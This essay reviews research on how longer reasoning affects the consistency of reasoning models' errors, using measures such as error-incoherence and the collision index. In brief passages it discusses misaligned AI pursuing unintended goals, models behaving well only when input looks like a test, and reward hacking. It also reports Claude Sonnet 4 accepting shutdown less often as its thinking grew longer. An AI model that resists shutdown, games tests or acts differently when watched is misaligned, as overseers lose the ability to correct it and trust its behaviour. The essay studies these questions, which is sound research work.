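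Sorting by length also sorts by difficulty. Accuracy fell steadily from the short groups to the long ones, and the researchers call it "perhaps unsurprising" that errors on harder questions are less consistent. Difficulty here means difficulty for models. Thinking length was about the same across the three hardest levels of GPQA's human difficulty ratings, but questions that made one model think for longer tended to make other models think for longer too, even those from different developers.

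Difficulty is still a possible explanation, even though the formula means that lower accuracy on a single question reduces error-incoherence if C doesn't change. Over a group of questions, error-incoherence also depends on whether the errors come from questions the model always gets wrong or from ones it sometimes gets right.

Error-incoherence can be much higher on harder questions even when the errors on each question are completely concentrated on one wrong answer (C = 1). Suppose a model always gets nine of ten easy questions right and always gives the same wrong answer to the tenth. Its accuracy is 90%, and its error-incoherence is 0 because its answers never vary. Suppose it also gets each of ten hard questions right 60% of the time, and gives the same wrong answer to a given question whenever it fails. Its accuracy on these is 60%, and its error-incoherence is 0.6.

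The researchers assume that the answer key has no mistakes, but any mistakes could add to this pattern. If the key is wrong, a model that reliably gives the true answer appears to make the same error every time, which counts as pure bias. The effect would be largest on easy questions, where models make few other errors.

The comparison across questions shows that errors on questions with long thinking come more from inconsistent answers. That inconsistency may include switching between the correct answer and a single wrong one, so the comparison doesn't show that wrong answers are more scattered when thinking is longer.

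The trend also appears on the other tasks, but they provide even less evidence about whether wrong answers match. On SWE-bench, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions an agent took. It rose most steeply for o3-mini, which started lowest, and less steeply for o4-mini, which started higher. A unit test can only pass or fail. If a test passes in a fraction $q$ of the runs, its average error is $1-q$ and its squared bias is $(1-q)^2$, so its error-incoherence is $q$. The measure therefore reflects whether the same tests fail from run to run, and it would not change if two agents failed a test because of completely different bugs.

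On the safety questions, the researchers scored answers against the option labelled as safe. Error-incoherence tended to rise with thinking length, but the results were noisier. The charts also leave out question sets without a noticeable trend, which makes the overall pattern look more uniform than it was. In almost every sample, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to one question about being disconnected. The researchers picked this example because its variance was among the highest in the dataset.

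They also removed the answer options from these questions and let the models reply freely. They converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the variance of the embeddings. Replies generally varied more on questions the models thought about for longer. There is no correct answer to measure bias against, so the result is about how much replies vary, not about errors.

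In the small-model experiment, each model learned to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The models had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, and each ran for 2,048 steps from 4,096 different starting points. Error-incoherence rose with the number of steps, which illustrates how small mistakes can build up over a long sequence. However, the models ran at temperature zero, so the variance comes from the different starting points and not from repeated attempts at one problem.

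### Longer attempts at the same question

The second comparison, between the longer and shorter halves of each question's samples, controls for question difficulty much better. On GPQA, with about fifteen samples in each half, Hägele and colleagues found substantially higher error-incoherence in the longer half for the commercial models and Qwen3, while average accuracy was similar. On SWE-bench, runs with more actions than the task's median also had higher error-incoherence and a similar score.

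If accuracy is also similar on each question, the wrong answers in the longer half must be more scattered. That would contrast with what Althoubi found when he switched thinking on, and a difference in measures couldn't explain the contrast.

The published figures leave one gap in this argument, because similar average accuracy doesn't guarantee similar accuracy on each question. Suppose a model has a default answer to each of two questions, right for the first and wrong for the second. Its short runs always end in the default answer, so they are right 100% of the time on the first question and never on the second. On each question, one in five of its long runs switches from the right answer to the wrong one or the reverse, so the long runs are right 80% of the time on the first question and 20% on the second. Average accuracy is 50% for both short and long runs, and every wrong answer to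 a given question is the same, but error-incoherence is 0 for the short runs and 0.32 for the long ones.

This pattern seems quite plausible for a model that sometimes second-guesses itself. The comparison therefore shows that answers vary more in long runs, and suggests that wrong answers also vary more. Calculating the collision index separately for the two halves would test this more directly, and Hägele and colleagues have released their data.

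The extra thinking may not cause the variation, because confusion on a particular attempt could lead to both. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values tilt their estimates, gives an example of such a common cause. On eight of nine questions, Claude Opus 4.7's estimates were less tilted when it thought for longer, but the first estimate in its chain of thought seemed to influence both the length of thinking and the tilt. If that estimate fell on the "bad" side of a threshold, the model tended to think for longer and to end with a less tilted answer. The correlation was therefore poor evidence that longer thinking reduces the tilt. The gap in error-incoherence could arise in a similar way if an awkward start leads to both a long chain and an unusual answer.

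Models may differ in how far length reflects this kind of struggle. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) found that redundancy in the thinking varied more between correct answers to the same problem in DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Distill than in Qwen3 and QwQ, another Qwen reasoning model. The paper suggests that the DeepSeek models think for longer when an attempt runs into trouble, whereas the length of Qwen3's and QwQ's thinking depends less on how the attempt is going. This is some evidence that confusion doesn't fully explain why longer attempts have more scattered errors, since Hägele and colleagues found higher error-incoherence in Qwen3's longer attempts too. But the redundancy test covered at most three samples per problem and only correct ones, so it leaves out any struggle that ended in a wrong answer.

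Another possible explanation is that a short chain can justify only one or two of a question's options, while the others become plausible only after a long calculation or an unusual reading of the question. Long chains would then end in a wider range of answers even if length did not affect the model's reliability. The prompts could also contribute, because if some sets of worked examples encouraged longer thinking, the two halves would contain different mixtures of prompts.

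### Larger budgets

The paper's best test of cause and effect is its budget experiment, because the researchers varied the amount of thinking themselves. They ran o3-mini and o4-mini at low, medium and high effort, and Sonnet 4 with budgets from 1,024 to about 16,000 tokens. Accuracy on GPQA rose with the budget. Error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The paper lists budget settings only for these three models, so the decrease seems to come from just o3-mini and o4-mini.

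The decrease is more interesting than its size suggests because accuracy rose at the same time. On a single question with single-letter answers, higher accuracy would raise the Brier version of error-incoherence unless the errors became concentrated enough to offset it. A decrease would therefore mean a higher collision index, in line with Althoubi. This reasoning doesn't carry over directly to a whole benchmark. A larger budget might turn questions that a model sometimes gets right into ones that it always gets right. The remaining errors would then come mostly from questions it always gets wrong, so error-incoherence would fall even if the collision index stayed the same on every question. The main charts also use reported probabilities, which makes the result even harder to relate to the collision index.

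Hägele and colleagues stress that the consistency of errors differs much more between naturally longer and shorter attempts than between budgets. But the difference between attempts is only a correlation, whereas the budget is an intervention. *Value Leakage* makes the same distinction and treats reasoning effort as the causal test, since a model's first estimate can't determine the setting the experimenter chose. If longer thinking were the main reason that longer attempts have less consistent errors, a larger budget should also make errors less consistent, at least when it leads to more thinking. For o3-mini and o4-mini, larger budgets made errors more consistent. Confusion, or some other common cause, therefore probably explains much of the difference between long and short attempts.

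A larger budget could also let more random variation build up over longer chains while leading the model to check its work more carefully, and these effects would partly cancel out. The researchers think better backtracking and error correction probably explain the improvement. They looked for signs of this by counting how often "Wait" appeared in Qwen3's thinking, relative to its length. This frequency had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA. On MMLU, more frequent use went with higher error-incoherence, the opposite of what one would expect if the word marked successful corrections.

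### Averaging several answers

Hägele and colleagues also tested ensembling, which combines several attempts into one answer. They collected 320 samples from o4-mini for each GPQA question and averaged the reported probabilities in groups of up to 32. To estimate the variance, they compared ten separate groups of the same size.

The variance fell in proportion to the group size, and the bias stayed the same. Statistical theory predicts this for independent samples, so the experiment is mainly a check that the theory holds in practice. If $B$ is the squared bias and $V$ the variance of a single sample, a group of $E$ samples has an error-incoherence of

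$$\frac{V/E}{B+V/E} = \frac{V}{V+E\,B}.$$

When $B$ and $V$ are equal, $V$'s share of the total error is 0.5. Averaging ten samples divides $V$ by ten, which lowers that share to 1/11, or about 0.09. The total error also falls, but never below $B$, because averaging doesn't correct a mistake that the model repeats in every sample.

Ensembling reduces error-incoherence by making the combined answer steadier, but the individual wrong answers agree no more than before. Unlike majority voting, it averages the attempts, so less common answers keep some probability. The researchers add that ensembling is often impractical for agents, since an agent usually can't undo its actions and try again.

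### Whether the results say anything about misalignment

Hägele and colleagues wanted to know how very capable AI systems would fail. A misaligned AI, meaning one that competently pursues a goal its developers didn't intend, should fail consistently towards the same outcome, which would appear as bias. Failures that vary between attempts look more like accidents. Because error-incoherence rose with longer thinking and more actions, the researchers suggest that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their blog post, they give the example of a nuclear power plant that melts down because the AI that intends to run it gets distracted by French poetry.

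They also looked at whether larger models fail more consistently. On MMLU, Qwen3's error incoherence fell with model size on easy questions. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In the optimizer experiment, bias fell much faster than variance as models grew, which the researchers take as a sign that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

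*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* accepts that the paper could fairly report that incoherence rises with task length, but disputes its account of model size. For example, Google's larger Gemma 3 models were less incoherent than the smaller ones on four of five groups of MMLU questions. The revised blog post calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent", which is fair.

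The critique's larger objection is to inferring goals from benchmark errors. A model that keeps choosing the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably misunderstands the chemistry, and there is no reason to think that giving that answer is one of its goals. Similarly, a small model that can't follow an optimizer's path has a large bias. Bias in these experiments mostly reflects a lack of ability, so how it shrinks in better models reveals little about what those models would aim for.

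The researchers' partial answer is that they measure outcomes. A model that secretly pursued its own goal would keep producing the same unwanted outcome, which would count as bias whatever the cause. This works if the model acts on its goal during the test. A model that behaved well whenever its input looked like a test would show little bias.

An agent might also use different methods in different runs to reach the same goal. If researchers measured the methods and not the goal, they would find high variance. The measure also doesn't compare different parts of one run, so an agent could pursue a single wrong goal throughout a long task and still show high variance if it picked a different goal in the next run.

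One of the researchers replied to the 0.001 example that such a model would still be safer than one that fails consistently, because its bad behaviour wouldn't add up across copies and over time. That is a sensible point about many small failures, but it is less reassuring where one failure could do lasting damage.

The results may still be weak evidence about goals. A capable system with the wrong objective has little reason to choose randomly between better and worse ways of achieving it, so its failures would probably be fairly consistent. Inconsistent failures fit better with a system that is just making mistakes. But this argument is strongest when a model has a wrong goal it could pursue, and there is hardly any such goal in answering exam questions.

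Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. They believe the training objectives behind their tasks were reasonably well specified. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models become more capable, because better models will pursue the flawed objective more accurately. They therefore want more research on badly chosen training goals and on reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers intended.

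The researchers accepted some of the criticism. In a reply below the critique, one of them agreed that parts of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. The researcher also agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The abstract on the conference page describes models as becoming more incoherent the longer they reason, but the revised version applies this only to their failures. The blog post originally presented the results as "evidence" that future failures may look like industrial accidents, and now calls them "a piece of evidence".

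## What happens when the thinking budget is raised or forced?

No published study appears to have measured the collision index, or the entropy of wrong answers alone, at several thinking budgets, so the evidence on whether errors concentrate as budgets grow is indirect. Raising the budget setting sometimes produces hardly any extra thinking. When the model does think longer, the effect depends on the task. Forcing a small model to think far past the point where it would normally stop makes it less accurate, but it is unclear whether the new errors concentrate on one answer or spread across several.

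### Whether a higher setting produces more thinking

In Kraishan's experiment, only Claude Haiku 4.5 thought noticeably more when the ceiling rose. Other studies also found that such settings had little effect on how much models think. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) tested two models at different effort levels. On arithmetic problems, their thinking was about as long at low effort as at high. The difference was larger on logic problems, where the chains were already long, but still small compared with the differences between tasks. The paper concludes that the effort level is mainly an upper limit, and that training determines how much of it a model uses.

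In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), Claude Opus 5 answered 18 dilemmas 40 times each at every effort level. It produced visible thinking in none of its 720 answers at low effort, none of 720 at medium and 24 of 720 at high. Effort had no clear effect on its choices, but at those levels there was hardly any thinking that could have affected them.

The setting has a large effect on some other models. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025), raising the effort level increased o4-mini's thinking tokens more than eightfold, and raising the budget nearly tripled Claude Sonnet 4's.

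### Decision biases that persist

Kraishan used realized thinking to test whether longer thinking weakens decision biases. One of these is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. Each of 30 management decisions came in two versions, one of which added a feature that shouldn't matter, such as the irrelevant number. The models chose from 7 or 11 ordered options, ten times per version. The bias score is

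$$s = k\,\frac{\mu_T-\mu_C}{n-1},$$

where $\mu_T$ and $\mu_C$ are the average choices with and without the added feature, and $n$ is the number of options. The factor $k$ is 1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction typical of people.

The size of the shift did not reliably fall with more thinking in any of the four reasoning models. For Claude, the shift rose by about 0.003 with each doubling of the thinking it actually did, which is indistinguishable from zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 also showed no clear trend, over ranges that reached about 2,800 and 3,400 tokens respectively. The shift grew slightly for GPT-5.1, but that model never averaged more than about 225 tokens on any decision, so the result mostly compares a little thinking with none. With only five decisions per bias, the study could have missed a modest improvement.

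A persistent shift is related to error concentration, since a model whose samples all moved to the same worse option would show a shift. But very different sets of answers can have the same average. Suppose a model always chooses option 5 of 11 without the anchor. With the anchor, it might choose option 6 every time, or choose option 5 in eight of ten samples and option 10 in the other two. The average is 6 and the score is 0.1 in both cases, but the samples all agree only in the first. These decisions also have no answer key, so there are no wrong answers to compare.

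### Effects that reverse as the budget grows

Even when thinking does change a model's answers, a short budget can have the opposite effect to a long one. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, asked models what a speaker believes who says "Some boys play". People usually infer that not all of the boys play, although the sentence would be literally true if they all did. The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and stopped its thinking after a set number of tokens. For Qwen3-8B, the share of "not all" readings changed as follows:

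| Thinking allowed | Change from thinking off (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| 128 tokens | +37.2 |
| 512 tokens | +5.1 |
| 1,024 tokens | −21.8 |
| Until the model stops by itself | −28.2 |

The phrase used to stop the thinking mentioned limited time, which could have influenced the answers. But at 1,024 tokens, cutting the thinking off without that phrase produced a similar change of −24.4 points. With natural-length thinking or the highest effort, 30 of 40 open models moved towards the literal reading of "some" or "or", and four moved away from it. Althoubi's on/off comparison could miss a reversal like the one in Qwen3-8B.

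Kou and colleagues' results can't show whether errors concentrate. Their main test has two options, so if one counted as wrong, every wrong answer would be the same at any budget. The share of "not all" readings is also an average over many sentences, so it doesn't show whether the model's reading of a given sentence varies.

A paper in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) comes closer to measuring agreement at several budgets. GPT-5 rated the same ideas repeatedly at four effort levels. Average agreement between runs was above 60% at minimal effort, lower at low effort, and considerably lower at medium and high. Hägele and colleagues found the opposite for o3-mini and o4-mini, whose error-incoherence fell slightly with larger budgets.

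The difference may come from the task. On a science question, extra checking can bring more samples to the correct answer. A rating has no correct answer, so extra thinking might add variation without removing any. It also means that a change in accuracy can't explain the fall in agreement. But the ratings don't show how wrong answers would be distributed on a question that has a correct one.

### Errors on questions the model used to decline

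A larger budget can also change which questions a model gets wrong. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 models on factual questions without search, and told most of them to say "I don't know" unless they were sure. More thinking brought little or no consistent gain in accuracy for most models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of questions gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points between low and high effort. Of these new errors, 95% were on questions the model had declined to answer at low effort.

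Grok-3 mini, by contrast, made fewer errors on SimpleQA at higher effort, but in 93% of the cases where an error disappeared, it declined to answer rather than answering correctly.

Error concentration is harder to compare across budgets when a model answers questions at high effort that it declined at low effort. If it declines a question in all eight samples at low effort and gives eight wrong answers at high effort, the question has a collision index only at high effort. Restricting the comparison to questions with at least two wrong answers at every budget, as Althoubi did when comparing thinking on and off, would leave out many of the new errors.

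Zhao and colleagues compared one response per question at each effort level, so their results don't show whether the new errors concentrate on one answer. They found that gpt-oss-20b's chains returned to the eventual wrong answer more often at higher effort. But this repetition was within individual chains, and another chain for the same question might keep returning to a different answer.

### Forcing a model to continue

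Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, made reasoning models think for longer. A reasoning model ends its thinking by writing a special marker. Each time a model was about to write the marker, the researchers replaced it with the word "Wait". After a chosen number of repetitions, they let the model answer. They used three small models, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, which had learned to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

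On GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the smallest of the three models was right 82.2% of the time with its usual 385 thinking tokens. Its accuracy rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000, roughly forty times the usual length. Accuracy also rose and then fell for the other two models.

The researchers also reported that the entropy of the answers increased. On MATH-500, the smallest model's entropy was 0.02 with standard thinking, 0.12 at about 5,000 tokens and 3.0 at about 16,000. Accuracy fell from 83.2% with standard thinking to 78.3%. However, this is not the entropy that matters for error concentration, so the increase is not strong evidence that forced thinking scatters a model's answers.

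After each "Wait", Ghosal and colleagues kept the chain written so far and sampled several answers from that point. Their entropy therefore describes the answers that follow one fixed chain, whereas majority voting and the collision index use independent chains. Suppose half of a model's chains conclude that the answer is 7, the other half conclude that it is 9, and the model always reports its chain's conclusion. The entropy after any one chain is zero, but over independent chains it is 1 bit. In general,

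$$H(\text{answer}) = H(\text{answer}\mid\text{chain}) + I(\text{answer};\text{chain}),$$

where the last term measures how much the answer depends on which chain the model happened to write. Ghosal and colleagues measured only the first term on the right.

The low entropies with standard thinking, 0.02 on MATH-500 and 0.23 on GSM-8K, show only that a finished chain nearly determines the answer. Independent chains could still have reached many different answers, so the low entropies do not establish Althoubi's interpretation that the answers were already concentrated.

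A high entropy after a fixed chain would be more informative, because the entropy over independent chains is on average at least as large. But 3.0 seems too high to be the entropy of distinct final answers. At 78.3% accuracy, the split between right and wrong contributes at most about 0.75 bits. The other 2.25 bits would have to come from the 21.7% of answers that are wrong, whose entropy would have to average more than 10 bits. That is equivalent to over a thousand equally common wrong answers per question, or more if the paper used natural logarithms.

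The likely explanation is that the entropy covers the wording of the final answer as well as its value. The paper's formula uses the probability the model gives to the answer it writes, so "70,000 dollars" and "The profit is 70,000" would count as different outcomes. Some of the increase in entropy could then come from more varied or garbled wording. The experiment shows that long forced extensions make the model's output less predictable and less accurate, but not that its wrong answers vary more in value.

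Ghosal and colleagues also argue that the early gain in accuracy is an illusion caused by randomness. In their simplified model, the answers form a bell curve centred away from the best answer. Widening the curve at first puts more answers near the best one, but widening it further puts too many far away. This could happen on questions where the reasoning model's usual answer is wrong, but extra randomness can only reduce accuracy where its usual answer is right, and it began with 82.2% of its GSM-8K answers correct. The rise to 87.3% seems at least as likely to come from the model correcting its mistakes.

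The paper's examples suggest that a model can go from a correct answer to a wrong one in different ways as it thinks longer. In one, a family adopts 7 kittens, one of its cats has three times that many, and another has 12. With at least 256 thinking tokens, the model correctly answered 40. With at least 2,048, it answered 33, an earlier subtotal that leaves out the adopted kittens. In another, the model correctly simplified √242 to 11√2 after 256 tokens but answered "2" after 2,048.

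Other chains could easily make the same mistake with the kittens, while the answer "2" looks more like a fragment of an unfinished calculation. Forced extension may well produce both kinds of error, and a few single chains can't show which is more common. The results may not hold for larger models, which the researchers did not test.

### Correct answers lost along the way

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, looked at the loss of correct answers question by question. They gave four models 2,017 questions from GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, with seven limits on the length of the reply, from 64 to 4,096 tokens. They then sorted the questions into four categories for each model:

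- always right
- always wrong
- wrong at first, then right at every higher limit
- "non-monotone", meaning right at one limit and wrong at a higher one.

Between 3.6% and 25.8% of questions were non-monotone, depending on the model and benchmark. Excluding replies that the limit had cut off lowered the highest share to 19.1%.

It seems doubtful that these losses come from overthinking, as the researchers claim. The prompt never mentions the limit, so the model can't adapt to it. If a reply finishes within 512 tokens, raising the limit to 1,024 should leave it unchanged, especially at temperature zero. When two finished replies differ, the cause is probably small numerical differences between runs or hosting services. Llama-3 8B had by far the most of these cases, and its replies came from three different hosting companies.

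Random variation can easily make a question non-monotone. Suppose a model has an even chance of getting a question right on each run, whatever the limit. Three finished replies then have eight equally likely sequences of right and wrong, and in four of them a wrong answer follows a right one.

The study also can't show which wrong answers replaced the correct ones, because it recorded only whether each reply was right and used one run per limit. It left out dedicated reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, although it did test Qwen3-32B, which writes thinking tokens.

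Interrupting a single chain gives better evidence that continued thinking can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In *Don't Think Longer, Think Wisely*, An, Wang and colleagues (2025) split chains from two 1.5-billion-parameter models into segments, using words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" as guides. After each segment, they inserted a phrase announcing the final answer and sampled ten short completions. In many chains that ended in a wrong answer, the correct answer had been likely earlier.

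Ending the chains at such points corrected 15.6% of one model's wrong responses and 7.8% of the other's. The researchers needed the answer key to choose where to stop, so these figures don't show what a user could gain. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) also found that reasoning models often reach a correct answer early but end with a wrong one, on both text questions and questions with images.

An early correct answer may still be a lucky guess. A model that switches between four options is likely to pick the right one at some point. Even ten correct completions out of ten don't rule this out, because they all continue the same reasoning chain and may repeat its guess. Lucky guesses should be rarer in An and colleagues' experiment, which used open-ended mathematics problems.

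One could test this by sampling many full continuations from the point where the answer was correct. If most kept the correct answer, the model probably lost it by chance the first time. If most lost it, their final answers would show whether the model tends to move to one particular wrong answer or to many.

### Tasks on which longer thinking hurts

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which longer thinking lowers accuracy. They tested nine models in two ways. In the controlled version, they requested a budget or effort level and told the model to use all of its thinking tokens. In the natural version, they set no budget, sampled five responses per question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones.

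One task mentions two objects, such as an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probability puzzles or computer code, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. With the probability puzzles, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its thinking grew longer.

Another version imitates famous puzzles. For example, one question gives the probability that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models often recognized the famous problem and tried to solve it instead. This kind of mistake could easily lead many samples to the same wrong answer, such as 23, the solution to the birthday problem. However, the main results report accuracy, not how often particular wrong answers recurred.

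In a third task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study hours correlated most strongly with actual grades, at 0.73. With longer thinking, Opus 4's predictions followed study hours less closely and depended more on sleep and stress. This is the paper's best sign that errors move in a common direction, because the model relied more on the same misleading features across many students. Repeated predictions for one student could still differ. Adding examples of real students and their grades to the prompt largely removed the shift toward sleep and stress.

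Errors on the logic puzzles, which require matching people with their properties from a list of clues, seem more likely to scatter across different answers. The shortest chains worked through the clues systematically, while the longest often tried every possible arrangement and included doubts about earlier deductions. Chains that wander in different directions seem likely to end in different wrong answers, but this guess is based on the researchers' description of the reasoning, not on a count of the answers.

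On these puzzles, all nine models were less accurate in their naturally longer responses. But when the researchers requested more thinking, four became more accurate, and most of the others showed no clear trend. As in Hägele and colleagues' study, a naturally long reasoning chain may often mean that the attempt was already going badly.

The researchers also asked models whether they would accept being turned off. With longer thinking, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted this fell from 60% to 47%. Each question offers only two choices, so any answer that changed had to switch to the one alternative. This result is therefore weak evidence about tasks where a model can be wrong in many ways.

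Harm from longer thinking also depends on how hard the task is. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people believe. Raising the effort level did not significantly change accuracy on two simpler benchmarks, and the paper attributes the harm to highly complex questions.

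## Why would more thinking settle on one wrong answer?

More thinking could concentrate a model's errors on one answer just by correcting the scattered ones. If a model corrects its random slips but not a misreading common to many of its chains, that misreading causes a growing share of the remaining errors. This is the simplest explanation for Althoubi's results, and no published evidence rules it out. Two other mechanisms may contribute. A chain may settle on an answer early and keep it, and reinforcement learning may leave a model with fewer ways to approach a question. However, long chains also give a model more chances to make mistakes, which would scatter its errors.

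### Slips and traps

Suppose a question contains a trap, such as an easily misread phrase, that leads 15% of a model's samples to the same wrong answer. With little thinking, another 30% of samples go wrong through slips, such as a dropped minus sign, each leading to a different answer. The trap accounts for 15 of every 45 wrong samples, so two wrong answers match with probability (15/45)², or about 0.11.

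With more thinking, the model corrects most of its slips, and only 5% of samples still end in one. The trap now accounts for 15 of every 20 wrong samples, so the collision index is (15/20)², or about 0.56. The index is five times as high as before, although the trap leads to the same number of wrong samples and accuracy has risen from 55% to 80%.

Althoubi compared only problems that both modes got wrong, but that doesn't remove this effect, because a model can still make fewer slips on each of those problems with thinking on.

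One way to check whether a trap has become more attractive is to count matching errors among all pairs of samples, including pairs with correct answers. If a question has $N$ samples in total, of which $n_a$ give the wrong answer $a$, this rate is

$$M = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

In the example, M is about 0.15², or 0.0225, at both levels of thinking. A rise in M would mean that thinking leads more samples to a shared wrong answer. M is zero for questions with no errors, so the two modes can be compared on every question. Althoubi's released records include the graded answer for each sample, so anyone could calculate M from them.

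Some evidence suggests that models have traps of this kind. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested models on versions of the same questions altered without changing their meaning. Among the errors it classed as consistent, 77.7% were the identical wrong answer in all three versions. The figure was 68.5% when the alteration was a paraphrase. A random error would rarely recur in all three versions, but counting only consistent errors makes a high figure likely.

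Chains for the same question also tend to pass through the same wrong answers on the way to a final answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut chains off after each sentence and made the model answer at once. They compared the temporary answers that gpt-oss-20b gave in separate chains for the same MATH-500 problem. For a typical pair of chains, 71% of the distinct temporary answers appeared in both. Some of the shared answers may just be intermediate results that every solution has to calculate, such as x in a problem that asks for 2x. The analysis covered only chains in which thinking had improved the answer, so the temporary answers were mostly wrong ones that the model later dropped.

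Thinking can also remove some systematic mistakes. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) asked seven models which of two letters appeared more often in a sequence. Without thinking, their answers depended too heavily on the last few letters, a bias that would push many samples towards the same wrong answer. With thinking, every position counted almost equally.

The collision index can rise even if thinking weakens the trap, as long as slips fall by a larger factor. If the trap's share drops from 15% to 5% while slips drop from 30% to 5%, the index rises from 0.11 to (5/10)² = 0.25. It stays at 0.11 only if the trap's share falls by the same factor as slips, to 2.5%.

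### Settling on an answer early

A wrong answer may survive long thinking because a chain of thought reaches it early and the rest of the chain supports it. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, tested how much the first step of a chain determines its final answer. They sampled 64 chains for each of 60 AIME questions from Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, and had the model answer from that step alone.

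When this first answer was wrong, the chain's final answer was correct 40% less often. Excluding questions that the model always or never got right, the drop was 43% on the hardest questions and 33% on the easiest. A first step defined this way can contain a complete attempt at the problem, so it isn't surprising that it predicts the result. Questions also vary in difficulty within each of the three difficulty levels, which could explain part of the drop.

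Liao and colleagues then changed the first step themselves. They took the conclusion of a correct response, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and used the rest as the first step of a new chain. In a second version, they also changed the correct number wherever it remained, by 1 or 10. Both versions ended with "Alternatively", and the model continued from there:

| Model | Accuracy after a correct first step | Accuracy after an altered first step |
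| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

This is good evidence that an early error can cause a wrong final answer. But the planted text came from a finished solution, and the model may have copied its number. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that models given a completed chain tend to repeat the answer stated in it, even if the reasoning supports a different one. Liao and colleagues removed the most obvious statements of the answer, but the altered number was still in the text.

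Qwen3-8B was affected less, and it wrote about 8,000 tokens after the first step, compared with about 1,000 for the other model. Longer thinking may weaken the influence of the first step, whether that step is right or wrong, since Qwen3-8B also abandoned more correct first steps. With only two models, this is little more than a guess.

*TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest picture of a wrong idea persisting. The researchers built 125 interactive visual puzzles like those websites use to tell people from bots, then examined the thinking in all 293 failed attempts by three open-weight models on one version of each puzzle. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the wrong belief behind each failure, such as a misreading of the screen, and one of the researchers agreed with 92% of 50 sampled labels.

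In 68% of the failures, the wrong belief appeared within the first two steps, when a typical attempt had used 18% of its thinking tokens. The models questioned the belief in 89.4% of the failures but gave it up in 7.5%. In 58 attempts, the model reached the correct solution while thinking, and in 36 of those it went back to its original belief. In one puzzle, a model correctly calculated where a falling block would land but was unsure how far the block would fall, so it submitted the cell it had chosen first.

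The 7.5% figure doesn't show how often models give up wrong beliefs in general, because the researchers looked only at failures. Suppose 600 attempts start with a wrong belief, and in 200 of them the model drops it and solves the puzzle. If the model also drops it in 30 of the 400 failures, a study of failures would report 7.5%, but the true rate would be 230 out of 600, or 38%.

Other results in the paper suggest that more thinking often helps. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 29.6% of the puzzles at its lowest effort level and 74.4% at its highest, while Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly improved. The extra effort must have corrected or prevented many of Sonnet's wrong conclusions.

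Ding and colleagues also report that models invent more evidence for a wrong belief when they think longer. The share of failures with at least one made-up observation rose from 58% in the shortest quarter of attempts to 85% in the longest. But a longer attempt is more likely to contain a made-up observation even if the rate per token stays the same. If an attempt has a 58% chance of containing one, an attempt twice as long would have an 82% chance.

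*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) shows that whether a model sticks with a wrong answer depends on the difficulty of the problem. It used simulators to check every solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposed while thinking about puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. On moderately hard puzzles, the model usually proposed wrong solutions first and correct ones later. On the hardest, it never found a correct solution and often stuck with an early wrong one. However, an eight-disc Tower of Hanoi takes 255 moves, and two wrong lists of that length are unlikely to be identical, so a model could stick with its first solution in every chain and still give a different wrong answer each time.

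Early commitment in general can also explain why a trap survives long thinking, but it makes errors concentrate only if most chains start by falling into the same trap. If ten chains start with ten different wrong answers and never revise them, they end with ten different wrong answers. The same limit applies to the theoretical model in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), in which each chain draws a first hypothesis at random and then tends to reinforce it.

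It is also unclear when models usually commit to an answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, fewer than 5% of the chains that ended correctly already gave the right answer after one step. Scalena and colleagues found that the answer often became stable after one particular sentence, which came 13–23% of the way through the chain for a Gemma model and 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. Both results are mainly about successful chains, and wrong answers may form differently.

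Evidence from inside the models is even more limited. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that one reasoning model's final answer could be partly predicted from its internal activity, but changing that activity rarely changed the answer. The activity might reflect features of the question that make an answer likely, rather than a decision that the later thinking follows.

### Fewer paths after training

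Training could explain why so many chains start the same way. When reinforcement learning rewards correct final answers, approaches that a model rarely tries have few chances to be rewarded, so they can become even rarer.

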